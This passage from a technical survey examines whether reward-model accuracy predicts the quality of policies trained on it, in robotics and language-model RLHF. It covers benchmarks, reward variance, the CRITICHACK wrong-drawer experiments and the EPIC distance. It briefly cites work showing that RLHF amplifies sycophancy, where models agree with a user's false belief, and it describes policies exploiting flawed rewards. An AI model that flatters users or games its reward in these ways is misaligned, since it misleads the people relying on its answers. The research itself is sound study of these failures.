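| The rewards have the same form and differ widely in quality | Shown for versions of one model on three Robomimic tasks. Whether accuracy can separate two good rewards is unknown. |
| The test pairs come from the conditions in which the policy will be trained | Shown in the cube and Meta-World experiments, with few rewards and one exception. It is an inference for changes that nobody planned. |
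| The test includes failed attempts | The Robometer experiments show that failures in the training data improve both ranking and learning speed. That a test with failures predicts success better than a test on demonstrations is partly an inference. |
| The policy stays close to behaviour in the test set | Inferred from the use of DSRL and offline training. None of these experiments trained a restricted and an unrestricted policy on the same rewards to compare them. |
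| The measure gives extra weight to overrated failures | Inferred from individual mistakes, such as full marks for a closed drawer or the wrong object. |

The most practical way to meet several of these conditions is to train a policy briefly, record its attempts, have someone judge pairs of them, and measure accuracy on these new pairs before starting the full set of training runs. This would catch errors that appear early, but the test would not include behaviours that the policy discovers only after long training.

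## How well accuracy predicts policy quality in language models

Language-model researchers have compared accuracy with policy quality for far more reward functions than roboticists have, up to 113 in one experiment. How well accuracy predicts policy quality depends on how the reward function is used to improve the policy.

### Picking an answer or training on the scores

The policy here is a language model that writes an answer to a prompt. A learned reward function, which language model researchers call a *reward model*, gives the whole answer one score, so each episode is a single decision.

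In *best-of-N sampling*, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. In *policy-gradient training*, the program updates the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. PPO and RLOO both work this way. RLOO is simpler, and compares each answer with the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

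Best-of-N optimizes the reward less strongly than policy-gradient training does. It can only choose an answer that is among the N samples, so best-of-16 cannot make any answer more than 16 times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the test answers come from the starting policy, the coverage factor $K$ from the regret decomposition is at most 16. Policy-gradient training has no such limit, although a penalty for moving away from the starting model often slows the change in the policy.

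No program can compute the true quality of an essay, so most of these experiments use another reward model as the *standard* and treat its scores as the true reward.

### Accuracy and regret for ten reward models

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models from one Llama model and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model then served in turn as the standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

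$$\frac{J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised on the standard and $\hat\pi$ is the one optimised on the reward being tested. If their scores under the standard are 2, 6 and 5, the policy achieved 75% of the possible improvement.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also scored the most accurate reward's policy by its rank among the nine, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.52 with PPO, while a random choice would average 0.31. Accuracy was therefore useful for choosing a reward, but the most accurate reward often did not produce the best policy.

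Like RoboReward's correlation, these figures may overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality, because the ten rewards were versions of one model and differed only in random label noise. Reward models from different teams can have different systematic biases, which accuracy may not reveal.

Several changes to the test set affected the correlation:

- *Quality of the answers.* For PPO, accuracy predicted best when the preferred answers were among the best available and the rejected ones were average. For best-of-N, it helped to compare average answers with poor ones. PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so mistakes among good answers probably matter more.
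- *Number of answers.* Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the margins of error. With a fixed budget of comparisons, extra answers brought no clear benefit for PPO.
- *Choice of prompts.* For best-of-N, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on maths, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt reached at most 0.34. PPO showed no such pattern, but its correlation weakened as the researchers reworded more of the test prompts.
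- *Source of the answers.* Answers from the policy's own starting model gave the highest correlation of four models for PPO and the lowest for best-of-N. The starting model's answers may differ a lot from those the trained policy will write.

Accuracy would be a better guide to policy quality if the learned score were just the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise both follow bell curves with equal spread, accuracy is 75%, and on average half of an answer's lead in learned score reflects higher true reward. With less noise, so that accuracy is 90%, about 90% of the lead does. This kind of noise makes selection less effective, but choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set never lowers the expected true reward.

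Wen and colleagues found cases that this model does not explain. As they picked from more answers, the true score hardly ever fell with one standard but eventually fell for nearly every reward with another, even though some of the accuracies were similar.

### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

An accurate reward can also fail to help because it gives likely answers nearly equal scores. In the simplest kind of policy, which stores a separate weight for every answer, a policy-gradient step changes the weight of answer $y$ in proportion to

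$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy has four possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Flat reward | Spread-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 1/3 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| B | about 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | about 1/3 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
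| Gibberish | almost 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The flat reward orders all six pairs correctly. The spread-out reward reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 83%. But it raises the weight of answer A by 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2, compared with 1/3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.007 for the flat reward. One update with a step size of 1 raises the average true reward from 0.50 to 0.547 using the spread-out reward and to 0.502 using the flat one.

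Both rewards cover a wide range, but nearly all of the flat one's range separates gibberish from everything else, and the policy almost never writes gibberish. Rescaling the scores separately for each prompt would remove most of the difference in this small case.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. With the flat reward, it always picks the best available answer, but with the spread-out reward, it picks the worse of B and C when the samples contain both but not A.

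*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a general version of this result. Razin, Wang and colleagues define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores a reward gives to the policy's own answers. Raising the true reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times as long. Variance also depends on the policy. If a reward gives one excellent answer a high score and all others the same low score, a policy that sometimes writes that answer can learn from it, but a policy that almost never writes it gets almost no signal.

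One experiment used RLOO to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. One reward ranked answers in the same order as the true reward but gave them closer scores, so it was 100% accurate with a variance of 0.11. Another was only 66% accurate on the policy's own answers but had a variance of 0.63, and training on it raised the true reward considerably faster. In the first few passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward worked better than training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

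After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because the comparison included at most seven rewards and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate but have low variance.

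High variance alone is not enough to raise the true reward. Among four publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. In longer runs, training on a learned reward also made the true reward level off sooner, and sometimes fall, so accuracy matters more as training continues.

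### Good predictions for best-of-N, a plateau for PPO

*RewardBench 2* measures a reward model's accuracy on 1,865 prompts, most of them questions that people had asked a chatbot. On most of the benchmark, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87.

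Malik and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 and matched the training setup all produced policies that averaged around 60. Since Malik and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, these results would not show any later decline.

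Some reward models scored high on the benchmark but did not match the policy's training setup, and they produced much worse policies. The largest drop came when the reward model and the policy had different lineages. The policy was an early version of Tulu 3 trained only on example answers, while some of the reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both descend from the same base model, but different teams had trained them further. Policies were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The researchers therefore recommend training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, rather than downloading the finished reward model.

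*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also reports a gap between the two methods. Three kinds of reward model did about equally well in best-of-N, but two of them quickly led to worse policies under PPO.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The policy-gradient formula also shows why errors differ in their effects. Shang and colleagues give an example in which the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is zero, so the update pushes up the best answer by 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time.

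If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.9. The best answer now gets a push of 0.05 × 1.9 ≈ 0.1 and the mediocre one gets −0.05. This error is *beneficial* because the policy goes straight to the best answer.

An error in a bad answer's score is usually *benign* if the policy almost never writes that answer, or if the answer still scores below the policy's average, since training then makes it less likely. The most obvious *harmful* error is a very high score for a bad answer. A middling score can also do harm if the bad answer is common, since the policy may get stuck producing it.

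Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and using words in alphabetical order. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit of half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. When the reward required following both, the model learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

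They used the theory to define *harm-aware accuracy*, which forgives an incorrect ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They then trained four language models with 13 rewards each. These are the gains in true reward for five of the rewards:

| Reward model | Accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
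|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 86% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 2.19 |
| GRM 3B | 85% | 69–70% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 2.26 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 83% | 47% | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 | −0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | 81% | 74% | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 2.11 |
| Gemma 2B | 78% | 39% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.01 |

Accuracy on the training prompts was a better guide for choosing a reward function than accuracy on RewardBench 2. Choosing the most accurate reward function on the training prompts would have lost 16% of the best available gain, averaged over the four policies. Choosing by RewardBench 2 would have lost 21%, and choosing by harm-aware accuracy 6%. But all the rank correlations between these measures and the gain were below 0.4.

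The InternLM2 reward was the best of all 13 for OLMo, but training on it made two of the other policies much worse. A GPT model acting as judge preferred the trained Llama 1B to the untrained version in fewer than 1% of comparisons. The reward's harm-aware accuracy for that policy was in the middle of the range, so it would not have revealed the problem. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 83% for all four policies because the same test answers were used for each. A plausible explanation for the failures is that the two policies learned to produce answers unlike any in the test.

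### Benchmarks matched to the task

If a general benchmark predicts policy quality poorly, researchers can build one for the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions. Both answers in a pair are well written and factually sound, but only one meets the particular user's needs. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached about 75% accuracy.

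They then used six reward models for best-of-16 and PPO, with a small language model as the policy. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, higher than for two earlier personalised benchmarks. But with only six reward models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

Ma and colleagues also report scores of 0.92 and 0.93 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. The benchmark identified the best reward model for both methods. With six models, however, any ranking that gets first place right scores at least about 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order.

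Training on the least accurate reward, at 54%, produced the second-best policy. This was the InternLM2 reward that had ruined two of Shang and colleagues' policies. Two rewards with accuracies of about 66% made the policy worse than it was before PPO.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The more accurate of two reward models raised the share of highly rated search attempts from 19% to 40%, while the less accurate one led to a share about ten points lower. Like the RoboReward experiment on a real robot, this comparison included only two rewards.

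### Which lessons apply to robots

Matching the test to the training conditions matters for robots too, as Hwang and colleagues found with colour-swapped cubes. The difference between gentle and strong optimisation also matters. Fine-tuning a robot policy that stays close to its demonstrations is more like best-of-N, while training SAC from scratch is more like PPO without a penalty.

Reward variance also matters for robots, but differently. Choi and colleagues had already shown with their LiRE formula that widening the reward gaps among the best segments can improve a policy without changing the segments' order. But a robot's rewards add up over an episode, so a difference of 0.02 per step becomes 4 points over 200 steps. Whether a 4-point difference is enough for SAC depends on the temperature.

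The claim that errors on unlikely behaviour are benign is the least safe to transfer. The proof covers a single decision and a limited amount of training, and the longer the training, the less likely the behaviour must be at the start for the errors to stay benign. Tien and colleagues' arm almost certainly never spun at full speed in its first episodes, but it could reach that speed gradually because each small increase earned a little more reward.

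Most of the language models could also write acceptable answers before training began, so the reward only had to be higher for the better ones. By contrast, a robot that starts with random movements needs guidance before its first success. Adding a constant to every score has no effect in RLOO, which compares answers to the same prompt, but adding a constant to the reward at every step can make a robot avoid finishing its task.

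In robotics, a simulator can check success without relying on another learned reward. Language-model researchers can do something similar when questions have known answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an answer key provided the correct label for all 25,600 answers the policy wrote in each training run. The average reward never rose above the share of correct answers, so there was no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward. Robotics researchers can make the same check by recording success and learned return for every training episode.

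## When the success rate rises and the reward is still wrong

A policy that exploits an error in its reward usually does badly at the task, so a low or falling success rate is a warning sign. But a policy can get better at a task while becoming more prone to one particular mistake. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) found this with Robometer and RoboReward, two reward models that score videos of robots.

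### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If the attempt fails and the upper drawer has opened more than 20 mm further, it is a *wrong-object failure*. In most of the other failures, the robot makes little progress.

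The starting policy was a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO for 5,040 episodes. At the end of each episode, Robometer estimated the probability that the robot had succeeded, and that estimate was the reward. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives changes in percentage points.

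| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Robometer raised the success rate from about 17% to 27%, but wrong-drawer failures also rose more in every Robometer run than in any control run. A researcher who measured only success would miss this and conclude that the reward works. If the choice of reward made no difference, the two sets of runs would separate this completely in only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five (p = 0.008). Three more runs with each reward gave the same result.

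Liang and colleagues presented Robometer as less likely than RoboReward to reward work on the wrong object. Their recipe for Robometer ends an episode once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues used a second starting policy and a different drawer layout to compare the same test attempts before and after training on Robometer. Over five runs, of the attempts that had first failed for reasons other than the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 changed from success to the wrong drawer, and 50 changed the other way. Training mostly replaced ineffective attempts with effective ones, some of them on the wrong drawer.

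Policies from the first experiment also ran on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each condition had 120 trials. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of them, the policies trained on the simulator's measure in 10.0%, and those trained on Robometer in 24.2%. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-drawer rates between the two rewards runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points. The success rates were 10.8%, 20.0% and 17.5%, respectively, and chance could explain those differences.

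### An average over easy and hard pairs

Robometer had looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts. Luo and colleagues paired every success with every failure and calculated how often the success scored higher, counting ties as half. This figure, the AUROC, was 0.850. It equals Robometer's preference accuracy when the preferences come from a judge who always prefers a success to a failure.

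The figure combines two kinds of pair. Let $a_{\text{wrong}}$ be the accuracy on pairs of a success and a wrong-drawer failure, and $a_{\text{other}}$ the accuracy on pairs of a success and any other failure. The overall accuracy is then

$$w \times a_{\text{wrong}} + (1-w) \times a_{\text{other}},$$

where $w$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. The starting policy had 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures, so $w$ is 72/424, or about 0.17. Robometer's accuracy was 0.914 against other failures but only 0.539 against wrong-drawer failures, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The weighted average is

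$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Overall accuracy would have been 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored every success above every wrong-drawer failure. Overall accuracy therefore depends mostly on whether the reward can recognise a robot that achieves little. In the experiment with the second starting policy, overall accuracy was 0.813, but accuracy against wrong-drawer failures was 0.372, which is worse than guessing. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

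To find out what Robometer's scores depended on, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different written instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, up from 0.68 with the original instruction. Attempts that opened the top drawer, now the correct one, scored only 0.60. The scores depended on the kind of task the instruction described but hardly at all on which drawer it named.

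This can be true even though Liang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 97.6% on pairs in which only one video matched the instruction. Probably few of those pairs differed only in which of several similar objects the robot used. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such pairs to the training data.

### Why both outcomes became more common

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 against 0.61. A short derivation shows why training can still make both more frequent.

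Suppose training maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a whole attempt $\tau$, and a large $\beta$ means a strong penalty and therefore weak optimisation. Writing out the KL divergence turns this objective into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta), \qquad \pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

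where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL term is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$. It multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales.

When $\beta$ is large compared with the rewards, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$. Averaging over all attempts with outcome $c$ gives

$$\frac{p_\beta(c)}{p_0(c)} \approx 1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta},$$

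where $\bar r_c$ is the average reward for that outcome and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. It doesn't need to have the highest reward.

The starting policy's attempts had an average score of 0.32, because most were failures with low scores. With $\beta = 2$, wrong-drawer failures grow by a factor of 1 + (0.61 − 0.32)/2 ≈ 1.15, from 14.1% of attempts to about 16%. Successes grow by a factor of 1.16, from 17.2% to about 20%, and the other failures shrink from 69% to about 64%.

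Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, such answers become more common if their average reward is higher than that of answers that correct the user. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.)

Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than average ones, because $e^{r/\beta}$ grows fastest at high $r$. Luo and colleagues saw this in a separate experiment, where they kept the diffusion network fixed and trained only the choice among 24 sequences of starting noise. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, so the problem would have shown in the success rate.

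The rule is only approximate for the main experiment, because training the whole network can produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed. To test the rule, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until their average score had risen by as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over all eight Robometer runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. The predictions were less accurate elsewhere. For a reward based on a small success classifier, the predicted rise in success was 33 points, about twice the actual rise.

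### Predicting when the robot will stack the wrong cube

In a second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or a similar red, sits nearby. The starting policy mostly reaches for one position, whichever cube is there, so it usually stacks the other cube if the two trade places. Each wrong stack therefore replaces a correct stack rather than an attempt that achieves nothing, so the rule has to compare the average scores of wrong and correct stacks.

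Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the lower of the two positions. Luo and colleagues used this to make predictions for three arrangements before training on any of them:

| Position of target | Colour of decoy | Score, wrong stack | Score, correct stack | Prediction | Wrong stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Similar red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
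| Lower | Similar red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Upper | Similar red or blue | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Success rose to at least 84% in the two arrangements where wrong stacks disappeared. Training on actual success removed wrong stacks in all three arrangements, so their increase in the first came from Robometer's scores.

A correct prediction also depends on comparing wrong stacks with the right attempts. In the second and third arrangements, the average score over all attempts was 0.34 and 0.30, well below the average for wrong stacks, so the comparison used in the drawer task would have predicted an increase in both cases. A researcher therefore has to know which attempts a mistake would replace, and this took a separate analysis of how the policy chose its cube.

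### A check before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's behaviour, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check to run before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test set.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they would replace.

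The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 episodes for a single training run. The labels can come from a simulator or, on a real robot, from a person watching the videos. Luo and colleagues scored the starting policy's 120 trials on the real arm. The average score was 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have flagged Robometer there too.

The predictions were correct for all nine combinations of reward, task and starting policy tested, and seven of them were made before training. But the tests cover only two tasks and some share a starting policy, so they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated tests would be.

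The check also works only if someone has thought of the mistake in advance and the initial policy already makes it sometimes, so it would probably not have caught the spinning arm that Tien and colleagues described.

### Scoring a picture with the other objects put back

If the check flags a reward, training more gently only slows the problem. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved was worse. Of the starting policy's 88 successes in 512, 85 had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm, and training with this rule reduced successes to 25.

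Their repair changes the images that Robometer scores. After each episode, the program restores the simulator to its state at each image, moves every object that the instruction does not name back to where it started, and renders the image again for Robometer to score. If the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new images show the arm in the same position but the drawer back where it started.

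On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The new overall average was 0.27, so the check no longer flagged the reward. Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own measure. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the problem, wrong stacks disappeared and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%, with about the same success rate.

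Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. The method needs no outcome labels, but training must happen in a simulator. It also cannot correct mistakes in how the robot handles the object named in the instruction.

Luo and colleagues trained policies on only two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward. They tested only the drawer task on a real robot, using three trained policies per reward. Both tasks also put a tempting wrong object next to the right one. The experiments show that the success rate and the rate of a serious mistake can rise together, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

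### Success without care or regard for the user

Most success conditions check only where the target object ends up, not how it got there, and they count all failures alike. In the Feeding task, for example, pushing the spoon into the patient's head counts the same as never reaching the mouth.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, therefore measure a user's preferences separately from success. They added 37 preferences to the simulated household tasks of LIBERO. Some concern the robot's motion, such as slowing down or keeping away from the stove. Others concern technique, such as picking up a mug by its handle, or the choice of object, such as using the upper drawer for food. Each attempt receives a satisfaction score $d$ of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, which counts only if the task succeeds:

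$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{attempt } n \text{ succeeds}]\; d_n.$$

In tests, the vision-language-action model π0.5 received each preference in its instructions but had no special training on preferences. On the technique preferences, it completed the task in 100% of attempts, but its preference satisfaction was only 25%. On the motion preferences, the figures were 97.5% and 24.4%. The model would appear to have almost nothing left to learn if it were judged by success rate alone.

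After fine-tuning on demonstrations that followed the preferences, success across all types of preference was 85% and satisfaction was 82%. In unfamiliar layouts, they fell to 37% and 28%. Because satisfaction counts only successful attempts, dividing it by the success rate gives the share of successes that also satisfied the preferences. That share fell from 97% to 76%, so most of the decline in satisfaction came from failing at the task.

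These results show a limit of using success to judge a reward, although the policies learned by imitation, so the results do not show that learned rewards cause robots to ignore preferences. If people prefer careful attempts, a reward fitted to their comparisons may train a careful policy that is slower and sometimes runs out of time. Another reward may train a faster, rougher policy that succeeds more often. The second reward would then score higher, even if the first better reflected what people wanted.

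Rough successes are easy to find. Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGrade*, collected 2,301 videos of real robots from 23 sources. Of the successful attempts, 38.9% involved a harmful event, a retry or both. Several sources specialise in failures and anomalies, so this percentage is not an estimate for robots in general.

In a separate simulated experiment, Navasardyan and colleagues trained policies to put objects in a basket. With the largest training set, even a policy trained on the cleanest demonstrations succeeded in 99% of tests but caused a harmful event, such as a collision or a dropped object, in 30%.

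Robometer and RoboReward scores may not reflect much of the difference in quality between successful attempts. On three tasks, a person ranked 10 to 15 attempts each from best to worst. Among the successful attempts, the rank correlation between the person's order and the model's scores was only 0.22 for both models. Ranking by the number of retries gave 0.78. The exact values are uncertain because there were so few attempts and only one person ranked them.

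### What to record besides success

Several measurements can show what a success rate leaves out:

| Measurement | Example of what it reveals |
|---|---|
| Type of failure, and any movement of objects the task does not involve | The robot opens the wrong drawer, or opens it as well as the right one |
| Harmful events and their severity | The robot finishes the task but spills a drink |
| Number of retries | The robot drops a part twice before fitting it |
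| Whether the robot could still finish after a failure | One failed attempt leaves a cup on the table, and another breaks it |
| Precision along the way | The robot fits a peg but pushes the box out of place |
| Satisfaction of each stated preference | The robot moves the mug but does not use its handle |

These measurements can also distinguish between policies that rarely succeed. In *RoboEval* (2025), two policies succeeded at stacking blocks 4% and 6% of the time, but one made the robot hit itself with its arms far more often.

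A simulator can measure most of these things from contact forces and object positions. To measure precision, *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) uses about 30 good demonstrations to learn which relations between objects must be exact at each stage, such as a peg's alignment with its hole, and then penalises larger deviations. Among successful attempts, the resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with human judgements.

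With real robots, a person still has to check the videos for harm. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised only about a third of the cases of severe harm.

They also combine several measurements into one score from 0 to 5, which agreed with people's choices in 80% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other in 88%. But a single score requires fixed weights. A robot that completes the task and causes severe harm gets 3 points, the same as one that stops safely after three of four steps. Those two results would matter very differently in a kitchen or a hospital, so an evaluator should report the separate measurements even when a combined score is available.

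## Scoring a reward without training a policy

Testing ten learned rewards with trained policies takes about 360 hours of computing, by the estimate given earlier. Several groups have proposed measures that take less computing because they evaluate the reward function directly. The most demanding need the true reward and information about how the environment responds to actions, while the least demanding need only ranked examples of behaviour.

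### Similar weights, different behaviour

In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, and a researcher who knows the true weights can check how close the learned ones are. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show why this can mislead. In their example, the user of a mobile robot cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Learned weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are as close to the true ones as learned weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but the first pair produces the better path on one route and the second pair does on another.

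Another experiment used random versions of three planning problems, two about driving and one about a robot arm serving drinks. The similarity of the reward weights correlated only weakly with how good the resulting behaviour was for the user, averaging 0.41 to 0.45. Scoring the behaviour itself also has a limitation, because a good score on one version of a problem did not guarantee a good score on another. The correlation between versions averaged 0.80 for the arm but less than 0.5 for the two driving problems.

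The weights of a neural network have no fixed meaning, so a researcher has to compare learned reward functions by the rewards they output. This is difficult because two functions can output very different rewards and still favour the same behaviour.

### Potential shaping

Suppose a drawer is either closed or open, and the agent can change this at every step. Reward A is 1 for each step that ends with the drawer open. Reward B is 2 for opening the drawer, −2 for closing it and 0 otherwise.

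| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to closed | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Closed to open | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Open to closed | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Open to open | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that opens the drawer immediately and leaves it open gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 under reward A. Under reward B, it gets 2 at the first step and nothing afterwards. If it waits one step before opening the drawer, it gets a discounted total of 1 under both.

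The two rewards differ by *potential shaping*:

$$R_B(s,a,s') = R_A(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, here 0 for closed and 2 for open. The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses reward by leaving it. Over an endless episode these gains and losses cancel, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policy is best, and designers often use it to give an agent earlier credit.

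Shaping can change preference accuracy, though. For example, suppose the drawer opens in one single-step segment and stays open in another. Reward A gives both segments 1, while reward B scores the first 2 points higher.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), to be zero for pairs like this. It first converts each reward to a *canonical form* without shaping:

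$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. A higher potential in state $s$ lowers the reward for every step that starts there, so subtracting the average reward for those steps removes its effect. The first term in the bracket removes the effect of the potential in $s'$, and the last term removes any constant.

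If both states are equally likely, a random step under reward B earns −1 on average from "open" and 1 from "closed", so the overall average is 0. The canonical value of the step that opens the drawer is then 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. Under reward A, all three averages are 0.5, and the same step has a canonical value of 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5.

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into the Pearson distance:

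$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. Rewards A and B have a distance of 0, but it would have been 0.38 without the canonical form.

Because correlation ignores scale, EPIC also gives a distance of zero between a reward and the same reward divided by ten. SAC with a fixed temperature could learn very different policies from these two rewards. EPIC ignores added constants as well, and these are harmless only if the agent cannot affect episode length.

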